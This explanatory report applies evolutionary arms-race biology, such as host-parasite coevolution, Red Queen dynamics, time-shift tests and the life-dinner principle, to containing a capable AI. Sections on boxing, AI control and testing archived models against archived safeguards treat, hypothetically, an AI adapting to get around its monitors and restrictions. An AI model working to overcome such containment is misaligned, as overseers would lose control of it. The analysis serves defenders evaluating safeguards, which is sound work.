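# When containing a capable agent becomes an escalating arms race, and when it stabilizes

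## What an arms race is and how it can turn out

An evolutionary arms race is a contest in which each side's improvement puts pressure on the other to improve. Biologists developed the idea for predators and prey, parasites and hosts, and cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks. It is also relevant to confining an opponent that can adapt. When a better safeguard replaces one that failed, will the opponent get around the new one too, and if so, will the exchange ever stop?

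In 1950 Australia released myxoma, a lethal South American virus, to control its rabbits, and their numbers fell by more than 90 per cent. Two years later, as *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (2023) recounts, the virologist Frank Fenner showed that, without anyone planning it, the virus had produced numerous variants, most of them less deadly, and the rabbits were evolving resistance.

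### Selection and coevolution

Selection makes variants that do better more common. Fitness measures how well a variant does, which for an animal is roughly how many surviving offspring it leaves compared with its rivals. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. Suppose one mouse in a hundred carries a variant that leaves 10 per cent more surviving offspring than the ordinary type. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 10 per cent each generation. It rises from 1:99 to 1:1 in about 48 generations, and after another 48, 99 per cent of the mice carry the variant.

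The same arithmetic applies to things that aren't born, such as computer programs. If a developer tests many versions of a program, keeps the ones that score best and builds the next batch from those, high-scoring versions spread. Training a machine-learning model also counts as selection in this broad sense, because it adjusts the model's internal numbers towards whatever earns a better score.

The ecologist Daniel Janzen gave the usual definition of coevolution in 1980: a trait in one population changes in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then evolves in response to that change. Oklahoma State University's teaching page *Coevolution* illustrates this with cats and mice. Cats that stalk well catch more mice and leave more young, so good stalkers become common. Mice that spot a cat from further away then do better than other mice. Once such mice are common,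 only even better stalkers eat well.

Both halves of the definition matter, but Yoder notes in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”* (2025) that biologists have seldom measured both in the wild. For milkweeds and the monarch butterflies that feed on them, a 2005 study measured selection on the plant's poisons, but no study measured selection on the butterfly's ability to cope with those poisons until 2021. Janzen also worried that two species may fit each other simply because their traits happened to be compatible when they first met. Similarly, an attacker may beat a safeguard with an ability it acquired for other reasons, in which case the failure by itself is poor evidence of an arms race.

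The term owes much to Dawkins and Krebs's *Arms races between and within species* (1979). They argue that an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which leads to a counter-adaptation. If this happens reciprocally, the result may be an "unstable runaway escalation". Some arms races are symmetric, such as the one between males competing for mates. Others are asymmetric because the two sides improve at different things, as when a cuckoo gets better at deceiving its host and the host gets better at detecting the deception. Containment is also asymmetric. In this report, the defender is the side that resists or contains (a host, a prey animal, a developer), and the attacker is the side that exploits or escapes (a parasite, a predator, a contained AI). The attack success rate, *p*, is the share of encounters that the attacker wins, so neither side is ahead when *p* is 0.5.

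### The courses a contest can take

Dawkins and Krebs wrote that runaway escalation "may" result, but often it does not. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* (Buckingham and Ashby, 2022) reviewed 219 theoretical papers going back to the 1950s and sorted the possible outcomes. The two populations can stop changing, keep changing in one direction, or oscillate, and either can die out at any stage.

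A contest is in a stable equilibrium when neither side gains by changing further. Often a single type prevails on each side. Myxoma virus and its original host, a South American forest rabbit, seem to be in this state. The virus causes a harmless skin growth that lasts some weeks, biting insects carry it to the next rabbit, and both species survive. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (2015) cites a point that Robert May and Roy Anderson made in 1983, that a contest between host and parasite can reach this harmless outcome only if the parasite's spread and how long a host stays infectious don't depend on how much harm the parasite does. Where they do depend on it, the contest can end differently, although textbooks have presented the harmless outcome as the natural one.

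A stable outcome can still be bad for the defender, since the attack success rate can settle at 0.9 as easily as at 0.1. Dawkins and Krebs recognized that one side might reach its optimum and thereby prevent the other from reaching its own. They contrasted this with flowers and bees, which may both reach a local optimum together.

An equilibrium can also be a lasting mixture of types. *Dynamics of disease resistance polymorphism at the Rpm1 locus of Arabidopsis* (1999) tested the arms-race account on a gene that lets thale cress, a small weed, recognise certain bacteria. If better resistance genes kept replacing older ones, variation at this spot in the genome should be short-lived. But the DNA sequences around the gene showed that resistant and susceptible versions had coexisted for millions of years. The researchers instead proposed "trench warfare", in which the resistant version repeatedly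 becomes more and less common but neither version disappears.

Other arms races end with one side winning. In 2011 laboratory experiments, researchers exposed populations of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to a bacterium that coevolved with them. Populations that reproduced only by self-fertilization soon went extinct, while those that mated evolved fast enough to survive.

In an escape, one side wins without the other dying out. It gets so far ahead that the other's variation no longer affects it, and mutual selection stops. The standard example is from western North America, where some newts carry the nerve poison tetrodotoxin and some garter snakes can eat them anyway. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two animals at 28 localities from British Columbia to southern California. They estimated how fast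 an average local snake could still crawl after swallowing a local newt, and treated the snake as unaffected if it kept more than 85 per cent of its normal speed. Where snakes are unaffected by every newt in the area, they can eat the more poisonous newts as easily as the milder ones, so selection by snakes no longer favours stronger poison, and extra resistance gives the snakes no advantage.

Ten localities were mismatched to this degree, and the snakes were ahead at all ten. Only four of them look like escape from a race, with moderately to highly toxic newts living beside the most resistant snakes known. At one of the four, a single amino acid substitution in a protein accounts for the extreme resistance. At the other six, the newts have little or no poison and the snakes have only the slight resistance of their ancestors, so the race seems never to have started. An attacker that always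 wins may therefore have escaped an arms race or may never have been in one. How common escape is among these animals remains unsettled, because *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) found snake resistance and newt toxicity functionally matched where the two species live together.

In directional escalation, which is what most people picture when they hear "arms race", both sides keep improving, so later versions beat earlier opponents. For example, when the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it evolve together in a nutrient-rich broth, the bacteria come to resist more viruses and the viruses come to infect more bacteria.

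In fluctuating selection, both sides also keep changing, but neither makes lasting improvement, because adapting to the current opponent makes a side worse against others. For example, biologists spent several years following New Zealand freshwater snails that reproduce by cloning, along with the snails' parasites. Clones that were common at the start became more susceptible to infection over time and then declined. Parasites that can infect the most common clones do best, so rare clones have an advantage until they become common themselves. Buckingham and Ashby warn that fluctuating selection is easy to mistake for escalation over a short period, because each swing looks like steady progress while it lasts.

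### The Red Queen

The best-known picture of a contest without end comes from the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen, and it began with fossils. In 1973 Van Valen took many groups of organisms and plotted the logarithm of the number of surviving members against their age. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010) describes page after page of these curves, most of them close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot means a constant risk of extinction. In the notation of Solé, in *Revisiting Van Valen’s Red Queen Hypothesis* (2021), if $N_0$ species start out and the extinction rate is $\delta$ per million years, then

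$$N(t) = N_0 e^{-\delta t}$$

species remain after $t$ million years, and half are gone after $\ln 2/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ that is about 6.9 million years. The figure is the same for species that have just appeared and for species that have already lasted twenty million years, so a long record of survival does nothing to improve the odds.

Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also evolve. A gain for one is a loss for others, and on average the gains and losses cancel. Every species therefore has to keep adapting just to hold its chances of survival steady. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

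Recent fossil evidence counts against the idea as a general law. Nautilus' *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do With a Species Extinction* (2025) reports University of Zurich work on 20,000 fossils of sharks and rays from the past 145 million years, in which younger species were more likely to die out. This conflicts with Van Valen's *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), which still held that extinction rates were constant in all or almost all ecologically uniform groups with usable data. The claim that all species must keep adapting has also been challenged. Vermeij and Roopnarine's *Reining in the Red Queen* (2013) used a simple evolutionary game with three species and found continuous adaptation by every player in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

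The mechanism has held up better than the law. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) reports support for it in many pairs of natural enemies, both those that escalate and those that fluctuate. The mechanism makes safeguards harder to judge, because an attack success rate that has stayed at 0.5 for years could mean either that both sides stopped changing or that both rebuilt everything every month and improved at the same speed.

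### Why escalation may not last

Many theorists hold that directional escalation, at least, must end. Best, Ashby and colleagues (2017) state in *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity* that arms races cannot go on indefinitely, because improvements reduce fitness in other ways and bodies have physical limits. The contest must eventually settle into an equilibrium or begin to fluctuate, and in a constant environment fluctuation is the only kind of continuing change that can last forever. In their models, when greater resistance helped against every parasite and had no such drawback, there was no equilibrium, and host and parasite both evolved to the limits the model allowed.

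Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with the bacteria and viruses in broth that supports this. After a long period of escalation, the two began to fluctuate. Different types kept replacing one another, but resistance and infectivity stopped increasing, apparently because resistance had reduced the bacteria's fitness so much that they could no longer respond. In soil, where nutrients are poor and resistance reduces fitness more, the same two organisms fluctuate from the start.

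This argument is strongest for contests along a single scale, such as milligrams of poison. Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a "chase", in which the victim can change in many ways and the exploiter has to follow, so no single trait needs to grow without bound. Buckingham and Ashby leave open the possibility that directional change could in principle continue indefinitely, if parasites pursue hosts through ever new combinations of traits and never return to old ones. Software safeguards can differ in many ways, which makes a chase at least as plausible a model for them as a race along one scale. The other premise, a constant environment, also fails whenever a developer gives an AI new tools or more computing power. Even where escalation must end, a defender cannot use the argument to predict when it will end or who will be ahead at that point.

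### Containment, and the questions to ask about it

Containment is any arrangement that limits what an agent can do or reach, whatever the agent wants. Boxing contains an AI by cutting its channels to the outside world. AI control contains an AI in use by monitoring and restricting it, and is designed to hold even if the AI works against it. The biology applies to either only if the AI can get better at overcoming its containment. Its adaptation channels are the ways it might improve: training, selection among models, and reasoning during a task. If none of these is open, a failed safeguard is a fault to repair, and the repair may well be permanent.

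If at least one is open, whoever judges the arrangement needs answers to six questions. Their order matters because an early answer can make a later question pointless.

1. Which course is the contest on? One failure followed by one repair is compatible with nearly all of them.
2. Which side is under more pressure to improve? A rabbit that loses to a fox dies, while the fox only misses a meal, an inequality that Dawkins and Krebs named the life-dinner principle.
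3. Which side can still change, and how quickly? Pressure achieves nothing in a population that has no better variants to offer.
4. What does each improvement cost the side that makes it, and against how many opponents does it work?
5. How do the defences affect one another? Safeguards that each work alone may help or hinder each other in combination.
6. Can the defender manage the pressure on the attacker, so that a defence which will not last for ever lasts long enough?

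## Testing which course a contest is taking

Biologists can find out which course a contest is taking with a time-shift test, in which they pit a defender against attackers from its own time, earlier times and later times. If the earlier attackers do worse than the later ones, the attackers have changed in between. The test can reveal this change even when attackers' success rate against defenders of their own time has stayed constant.

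The samples must remain viable until researchers test them. In *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella (2015) list seeds, eggs, spores and frozen material as samples that researchers can revive, and add that the test works best with hosts that breed quickly and can clone themselves. Few wild species leave samples that can be revived, so much of the evidence comes from bacteria and their viruses.

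### The procedure

1. Store samples of both sides at regular intervals, in a form that does not change in storage.
2. Revive them, and set each defender sample against attackers from its past, its present and its future.
3. Work out the share of encounters that the attacker wins, and enter it in a table with a row for each defender sample and a column for each attacker sample.
4. Read along the rows to see how the attackers changed, and down the columns to see how the defenders changed.

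*Oxidative stress constrains evolution of bacteriophage host-range diversity* did this with bacteria and viruses grown together. The experimenters took samples on days 4, 7 and 10, freezing the bacteria at −80°C and keeping the viruses at 4°C. They then put each virus on a layer of bacteria from the same day, an earlier day or a later day, and left it overnight. A clear spot, where the virus had killed the bacteria, scored 1, and an unbroken layer scored 0. The average of many scores is the attack success rate.

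Suppose a defender and an attacker each go through four versions. The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Each cell gives the attack success rate for that column's attacker against that row's defender.

**Directional escalation (invented numbers)**

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Defender 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
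| Defender 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Defender 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Here each new attacker triples the odds of success, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1 to 27:1, and each new defender cuts them to a third. The success rate increases along each row and decreases down each column, but stays at 0.50 on the diagonal, where attackers face defenders from the same period.

**Fluctuating selection (invented numbers)**

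| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Defender 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Defender 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Defender 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In this contest the defender returns to its starting form every four versions, and each attacker is best suited to the defender one version earlier. Attacker 1, the oldest, is therefore best suited to the defender just before defender 1. Defender 4, the newest, has the same form as that earlier defender, so attacker 1 beats it three times in four.

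The two tables have the same number in ten of their sixteen cells, where the opponents are contemporaries or one version apart. They differ only where the gap is two versions or more. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008) make the general point in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* that escalation and fluctuation produce the same rising pattern over small time shifts, so only long intervals can distinguish them.

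Their model of fluctuation has one gene with two versions on each side, and the attackers follow the defenders' changes after a delay. If an attacker sample is later than the defender sample by a time $D$ (negative for attackers from the past), the average success rate is

$$p(D) = \frac{1}{2} + a\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(D-\ell)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of a full cycle, $\ell$ is the attackers' delay and $a$ is the size of the swing. The second table follows from $T = 4$, $\ell = 1$ and $a = 0.25$.

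If both sides have stopped changing, every cell holds the same success rate, whether that is 0.1 or 0.9. If only the attackers have improved, success rises along each row but stays the same down each column. A column that stays near 1 from top to bottom is consistent with both an escape and a race that never started, unless the samples go back to a time when the defenders still made a difference.

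### Escalation in broth, fluctuation in a pond

The classic case of escalation is an experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus, published by Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey in 2002. They started with a single clone of each, so every later difference had to arise during the experiment. They moved a sample of the culture to fresh broth about every seven bacterial generations. According to Gandon and colleagues, viruses from later in the experiment infected more of a given bacterial population than viruses from the same time did, and viruses from earlier infected fewer. This pattern, which is consistent with escalation, held throughout comparisons spanning up to 30 transfers in either direction, or about 200 bacterial generations. Penczykowski and colleagues cite the same work as showing continuing coevolution within only 15 bacterial generations.

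Pond mud can preserve organisms from different years, much as freezing samples would. Water fleas of the species *Daphnia magna* lay eggs that can lie dormant in sediment for decades, and spores of the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, which infects and sterilizes the fleas, also survive there. For *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores from a shallow pond in Belgium and cut them into layers two centimetres thick. Each layer covered about two to four years, and the oldest was at most 39 years old. The researchers hatched the eggs and exposed the fleas to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

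Parasites from the same layer as the fleas infected 65 per cent of them on average, compared with 55 per cent for parasites from the layer below and 57 per cent for those from the layer above. Under escalation, the later parasites should have done best, but they did worse than parasites from the fleas' own layer in 11 of the 13 comparisons. The parasites had adapted to the fleas around them and lost that advantage within a few years, as expected under fluctuating selection.

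The infection rates can also help estimate how quickly the parasites adapted to the fleas. In Gandon and colleagues' model, contemporary attackers can outdo both their predecessors and their successors only if the gap between samples is more than twice the attackers' delay and less than a full cycle minus twice the delay. The layers were three years apart, so under this model the parasites must have been less than eighteen months behind the fleas. The model is very simple, but it puts an upper limit on the delay, which the infection rates alone do not.

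Only one of the two experiments by Decaestecker and colleagues showed a clear effect of date. That experiment used three parasite isolates from each layer. The other used one isolate per layer and showed no consistent effect. The researchers suspect that differences between individual isolates obscured the differences between dates.

They also measured how much harm the parasites did. Which fleas became infected fluctuated, and infection rates between contemporaries showed no net change over the decades. But the damage per infection rose steadily, as later parasites produced more spores and reduced the fleas' reproduction more. A tally of only wins and losses would miss this increase in damage, which a defender may care about more.

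### Two sides on different courses

Both of those studies assign one course to the whole contest. Britt Koskella's work on horse chestnut trees suggests that the two sides can follow different courses. The leaves contain bacteria and viruses that infect those bacteria. Koskella collected leaves from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park every month from June to September 2011 and froze them.

Koskella first tested September viruses against bacteria from different points in the season. The viruses were best at infecting bacteria from one month earlier and did worse against bacteria from even earlier in the season. That looks like fluctuating selection, since under escalation the viruses should have infected June's bacteria most easily.

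Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, then tested bacteria from a single month, September, against viruses from different months. They isolated 768 bacteria and revived and tested 737, each against 32 virus samples, one from each tree in each month. The bacteria resisted viruses from all three earlier months better than those from September, with no sign of weakening against the oldest, which suggests escalation. July's bacteria were susceptible to July's viruses, so the early virus samples were not simply weak.

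The two results are consistent because the first experiment filled in a column of the table and the second a row, and neither determines the other. The mechanism Koskella and Parr suggest is that a virus needs a particular adaptation to attach to a cell, while a bacterium that loses or alters the attachment site becomes resistant to every virus that uses it.

Bacterial resistance might also have come and gone, but too slowly to show in one season. The viruses typically have a new generation in under an hour and the bacteria in under a day, so four months contain many more virus generations. Dewald-Wang, Parr and colleagues (2022), in *Multiyear Time-Shift Study of Bacteria and Phage Dynamics in the Phyllosphere*, therefore sampled the same trees over four years and tested 12,288 pairings between 3,072 bacteria and the viruses from their own tree. They found the same asymmetry. Bacteria from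 2013 and 2014 tended to resist earlier viruses better than later ones, while viruses from those years were worse at infecting bacteria from the distant past than bacteria from their own time.

I would not rely heavily on the size of the effect, which was small. Only 163 of the bacteria, about 5 per cent, were susceptible to any virus sample.

The pattern was also clear in one group of bacteria, *Pseudomonas*, but not in the two other common ones. Viruses may weaken over years in a refrigerator, but excluding the oldest virus samples did not remove the bacterial pattern, and refrigeration cannot explain the results from the single season.

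### Ways to misread the result

A short run of samples can make a cycle look like escalation. By the formula above, attackers appear to improve steadily for half of every cycle. If a cycle lasts twelve years and the attackers are three years behind, success against a given defender rises steadily from attackers sampled three years before the defender to those sampled three years after. Anyone with six years of samples would see escalation, and only longer gaps between attacker and defender would show the fall on either side. Dewald-Wang and colleagues call this a critical drawback of the test, since an escalating pattern can never quite exclude a cycle longer than the record. A contest can also change course, as Buckling and Rainey's bacteria and virus did in a longer experiment. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025), in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, reviewed more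 than fifty articles and found that short experiments often produce arms races.

**Blurred samples.** A layer of mud mixes several years together, which flattens the swings. In Gandon and colleagues' model, samples that each span a time $G$ shrink the swing by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\sin(\pi G/T)}{\pi G/T}\right)^2$$

A sample that covers a quarter of a cycle keeps 81 per cent of the swing, and one that covers half a cycle keeps 41 per cent. A sample that covers a whole cycle keeps none, so a contest that is still moving looks as if it had stopped. Decaestecker and colleagues saw a similar loss in their simulations, where each pond layer held ten to twenty flea generations. They also found that moderate pooling moved the peak from near-future parasites to contemporary ones. Gandon and colleagues suspect that pooling did not cause this shift, because thicker layers also put the samples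 further apart, and in their model the distance, not the pooling, changes the shape.

The rate of successful attacks can stay steady while both sides adapt. In the horse chestnut leaves, 90 per cent of July's bacteria resisted the July viruses from their own tree, and 89 per cent of September's resisted those of September, so attack success was 0.10 and then 0.11. But September's bacteria resisted July's viruses better than July's bacteria had, which shows that the bacteria had changed and that the viruses had adapted enough to offset it. Koskella and Parr regard this as a likely result whenever two sides adapt to each other.

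Keeping one side fixed avoids this problem. Researchers tracked changes in the myxoma virus by testing strains from different years on the same laboratory line of rabbits, and tracked changes in wild rabbits by testing them against the same reference strains of virus. This method needs an archive of only one side at a time. Researchers can tell whether that side has changed relative to the reference, but with a single reference opponent they cannot tell whether the change also helps against others.

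Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014), in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, point out that the usual bacterial experiment is short, starts without genetic variation and supplies plenty of food, all of which may favour an arms race. They reviewed the time-shift tests done by then and judged that fluctuation was more common in nature. But natural populations do not always fluctuate. *Long-term genomic coevolution of host-parasite interaction in the natural environment* reports a test of 17 bacterial isolates and 30 viruses collected from a Finnish fish farm between 2007 and 2014. The bacteria generally resisted viruses from their past, but only 24 per cent resisted contemporary viruses and 18 per cent later ones. The most recent viruses could infect nearly all the bacteria.

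The course of a contest probably depends on its conditions, whether in the laboratory or outside it. *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution* describes an experiment in which researchers kept *Pseudomonas* and its virus in soil that they left alone, mixed daily or shook continually in water. More mixing moved the contest from fluctuation towards escalation, apparently because bacteria and viruses met more often. A test under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the same two opponents would behave under another.

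A defender and an attacker can coexist for a long time without either responding to the other. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) discusses many experiments in which bacteria and viruses reached a stable state in continuous culture. Most of the bacteria had become resistant, and the viruses probably survived on a few susceptible ones sheltering in the film on the vessel's walls. The viruses need not have adapted. Even if both sides improve, each might have done so for reasons unrelated to the other. A control line that evolves without the opponent helps to identify the cause, because if it improves just as much, the opponent was not the reason.

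Jdeed and colleagues describe contests in which descendants of older, rare types repeatedly overtake the dominant ones. A biologist who tracked only genes, and not performance, would see types come and go, as in fluctuating selection, and miss that resistance and infectivity kept increasing. Similarly, a new software safeguard built from an abandoned design could look like a return to the past but stop more attacks than any earlier safeguard.

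### Testing safeguards and models

A developer who wants to run this test has to save working copies of both the AI and the safeguard. The AI copy includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and whatever else the model had at the time, including its instructions, tools, stored memory and limits on computing power. The safeguard copy includes the code, any monitoring model, the threshold for raising an alarm and the rules staff followed when an alarm went off. The test tasks and the definition of a successful attack have to stay the same throughout. A log of old success rates isn't enough, because it normally covers only AIs tested against safeguards from the same period.

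In some ways this is easier than in biology, because a stored model does not weaken as a refrigerated sample can, and a developer can repeat the same encounter thousands of times. That repetition is useful because the differences may be small. Detecting a gap like the one in the Belgian pond, 0.55 against 0.65, four times out of five at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes about 370 independent encounters per cell, or around 6,000 for a four-by-four table. But repeating one model's attempts does not make up for having only one model from each date, as the pond experiment with single isolates showed. Where a developer has several variants from the same period, it is better to test more than one.

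Some systems are harder to archive. A company that rents its model from another firm may lose access to old versions, and a safeguard that relied on human reviewers can't be stored in full. If a model learns during the test, it no longer matches the archived version, so testers have to restore its memory to the stored state before each encounter. They should still let it reason within a task. If the model can reason its way around a safeguard in use, it needs the same time and computing power in the test.

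No archive contains the future models that will attack the newest safeguard, so that safeguard's row includes only past and present models. A developer can look at how earlier safeguards fared against later models and forecast a similar result, but this assumes that the contest stays on its course.

Comparing only the newest versions cannot show whether a contest is escalating or fluctuating. Suppose the latest model gets past the latest safeguard half the time, as each earlier model did with the safeguard of its day. Both invented tables fit that record, but they support opposite decisions about reusing the first safeguard. Under escalation, the fourth model beats the first safeguard 96 per cent of the time, so there is no point in bringing it back. Under fluctuating selection, the fourth model beats it only 25 per cent of the time, and it is the best safeguard available. The oldest model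 is nearly harmless against the newest safeguard under escalation, succeeding 4 per cent of the time, but under fluctuating selection it succeeds 75 per cent of the time, which matters if anyone is still running it.

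## Comparing how strongly each side is pressed to improve

A time-shift test shows how two sides have changed so far, but not which will be ahead later. That depends partly on how much each side gains by improving, because selection works faster on a trait that strongly affects survival and reproduction. Biologists have two rules of thumb for comparing the sides, and they often give opposite answers.

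### A life against a meal

The life-dinner principle starts from a single chase, in which the rabbit risks its life and the fox only a meal. Dawkins and Krebs reasoned that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection, which would put prey ahead of their predators. They knew that a fox that keeps failing will starve. According to *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024), Dawkins and Krebs set this aside because such a fox may have bred before starving.

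The life-dinner principle would explain why most hunts fail. Humphreys and Ruxton, in *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma* (2020), list a Chilean sea star that catches less than 2 per cent of the moving shellfish it targets, pitcher plants that trap 1 or 2 per cent of visiting insects, and terns that catch a fish on 24 per cent of their dives. Even lions usually fail more than half the time. *Predation Under Heat Stress* (2026) adds success rates of 28 per cent for leopards and 5 per cent for grey reef sharks, and treats most such cases as confirming the principle. It also lists exceptions, such as diving beetles that succeed in 72 to 100 per cent of attacks.

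Low success rates are weak support, though, because other mechanisms can produce them too. The argument also has a gap, because it compares what each animal stands to lose in one encounter. Selection acts on what happens over whole lifetimes, and a predator and its prey may have very different numbers of encounters.

### Rare enemies

Dawkins gave the opposing rule, the rare-enemy principle, in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An abundant prey species is unlikely to evolve much in response to a rare predator. Suppose one fox lives among a thousand rabbits and attacks one at random each day. A rabbit that lives for a year has only about a three in ten chance of being attacked. The fox hunts every day, so it benefits constantly from even a slightly better way of catching rabbits.

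A similar asymmetry exists between insects and their parasitoids, the wasps and flies whose young grow inside another insect and kill it. As *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* (2005) points out, every parasitoid has to overcome a host's defences, but many hosts never meet a parasitoid. Humphreys and Ruxton describe the same possibility for parasites in general. A parasite is under more pressure than its host if resistance can ruin the parasite's chances of reproducing, while infection does the host little harm and many hosts never catch it.

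Biologists had noticed that the two principles conflict, but McLean and colleagues found no earlier formal analysis that combined them. They built two models that do.

### Adding up the pressure over a lifetime

The first model works out how much longer an animal would live if it did slightly better in encounters than others of its species. It uses these quantities:

- $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of prey and predators. Both stay constant, because a newborn animal fills each vacancy that a death creates.
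- $a$ is the number of attacks that each predator makes per unit of time, each on a random prey animal.
- $p$ is the attack success rate.
- $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the background death rates of prey and predators. They cover every cause of death outside this contest, such as disease, accidents and, for the prey, other predators that hunt in a different way.
- $b$ is the predators' sensitivity to hunger. The higher it is, the more likely a run of failures is to kill them.

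The predators make $aN_y$ attacks per unit of time between them. Each prey animal therefore faces $aN_y/N_x$ attacks, of which a share $p$ succeed, and the prey's total death rate is

$$\mu_x + ap\frac{N_y}{N_x}$$

A predator catches $ap$ prey per unit of time. McLean and colleagues assume that its risk of dying from hunger is inversely proportional to this catch, so that halving the catch doubles the risk. The predators' total death rate is then

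$$\mu_y + \frac{b}{ap}$$

An animal's average lifespan is one divided by its death rate. The model treats lifespan as fitness, since only living animals can produce the young that fill vacancies. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in $p$, downwards for prey and upwards for predators:

$$S_x = \frac{aN_y}{\mu_x N_x + apN_y} \qquad\qquad S_y = \frac{b}{bp + \mu_y a p^2}$$

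Selection is stronger on the prey, as the life-dinner principle would have it, when

$$b < (ap)^2\,\frac{N_y}{N_x}\,\frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}$$

A low $b$ means that missing a meal does a predator little harm, so the inequality keeps the core of Dawkins and Krebs's idea. But how low $b$ has to be depends on six other quantities, including the numbers of predators and prey.

If $a = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and both sides have a background death rate of 1, the threshold for $b$ is 0.25 with equal numbers of predators and prey, and 0.025 with ten prey per predator. The table shows how this difference affects a predator with $b = 0.1$.

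| Prey per predator | Threshold for $b$ | Selection on prey | Selection on predators with $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.33 |

With equal numbers, the pressure on the prey is twice the pressure on the predators. With ten prey per predator, the pressure on the predators is three and a half times the pressure on the prey. The stakes of a single encounter are the same in both rows, since the fox still stands to lose a meal and the rabbit its life. The balance shifts because each rabbit has a tenth as many encounters when there are ten prey per predator.

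Both formulas simplify to the share of a side's deaths that the contest causes, divided by $p$. In this model, the side with the larger share is under more pressure. In the first row, attacks cause a third of prey deaths and hunger causes a sixth of predator deaths. In the second row, attacks cause only 1 in 21 prey deaths, while hunger still causes a sixth of predator deaths.

This also explains a result that McLean and colleagues call counterintuitive at first sight. If predators die only of hunger and prey die only from attacks, selection is equally strong on both sides, whatever the value of $b$, because both shares are then 100 per cent. A hardy predator loses less time to hunger than a delicate one, but it also lives longer to begin with, so it needs a larger absolute gain to achieve the same proportional gain.

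Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics in 2009. As Humphreys and Ruxton summarize it, the asymmetry depends on what share of the prey's deaths the predator causes and how much the predator relies on that prey for food. A predator that kills many rabbits but lives mostly on mice puts heavy pressure on the rabbits, while they put little on it. The reverse is true of a predator that kills few rabbits but eats almost nothing else.

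Other causes of death reduce what either side gains by improving. A rabbit that will probably die of disease next month gains little from outrunning a fox this week. If background causes kill prey five times as fast as they kill predators, the threshold for $b$ falls to a fifth of its former value. Andrew Sih made the related point in 2005 that prey about to starve may gain nothing by escaping a predator.

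The current success rate also has a large effect, because the formula contains its square. With equal numbers and equal background death rates, lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.01. Predators that nearly always fail are therefore likely to be under more pressure than their prey. The ecologist Peter Abrams argued in 1986 that the life-dinner principle overlooks this, since a predator that catches prey too rarely also dies, only more slowly than prey that fail to get away.

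How much pressure hunger puts on the predators depends on the curve that McLean and colleagues chose. They wanted hunger to matter little when most attacks succeed and a lot when few do, and an inverse proportion is the simplest curve with that property. A steeper curve would put more pressure on the predators. Comparing the shares therefore gives a first estimate of which side has more to gain, and it is most useful when one share is several times the other.

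### Why the success rate can settle while both sides improve

The first model values a change in $p$ without specifying what an animal would have to do to bring it about. In their second model, McLean and colleagues give every animal a running speed, and the faster animal wins each encounter. Speeds vary within each species along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average predator is faster than the average prey animal by a gap $g$, the attack success rate is

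$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the difference between two such random speeds has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. A negative gap means that the prey are faster. The formula works equally well for poison against tolerance, or for any other pair of abilities that lie along a single scale.

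An improvement helps a side most when the two sides are level. The last column of the table gives the slope $e^{-g^2/4}/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, which is how fast $p$ changes as either side's average speed increases.

| Gap in predators' favour | Attack success rate | Effect of speed on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

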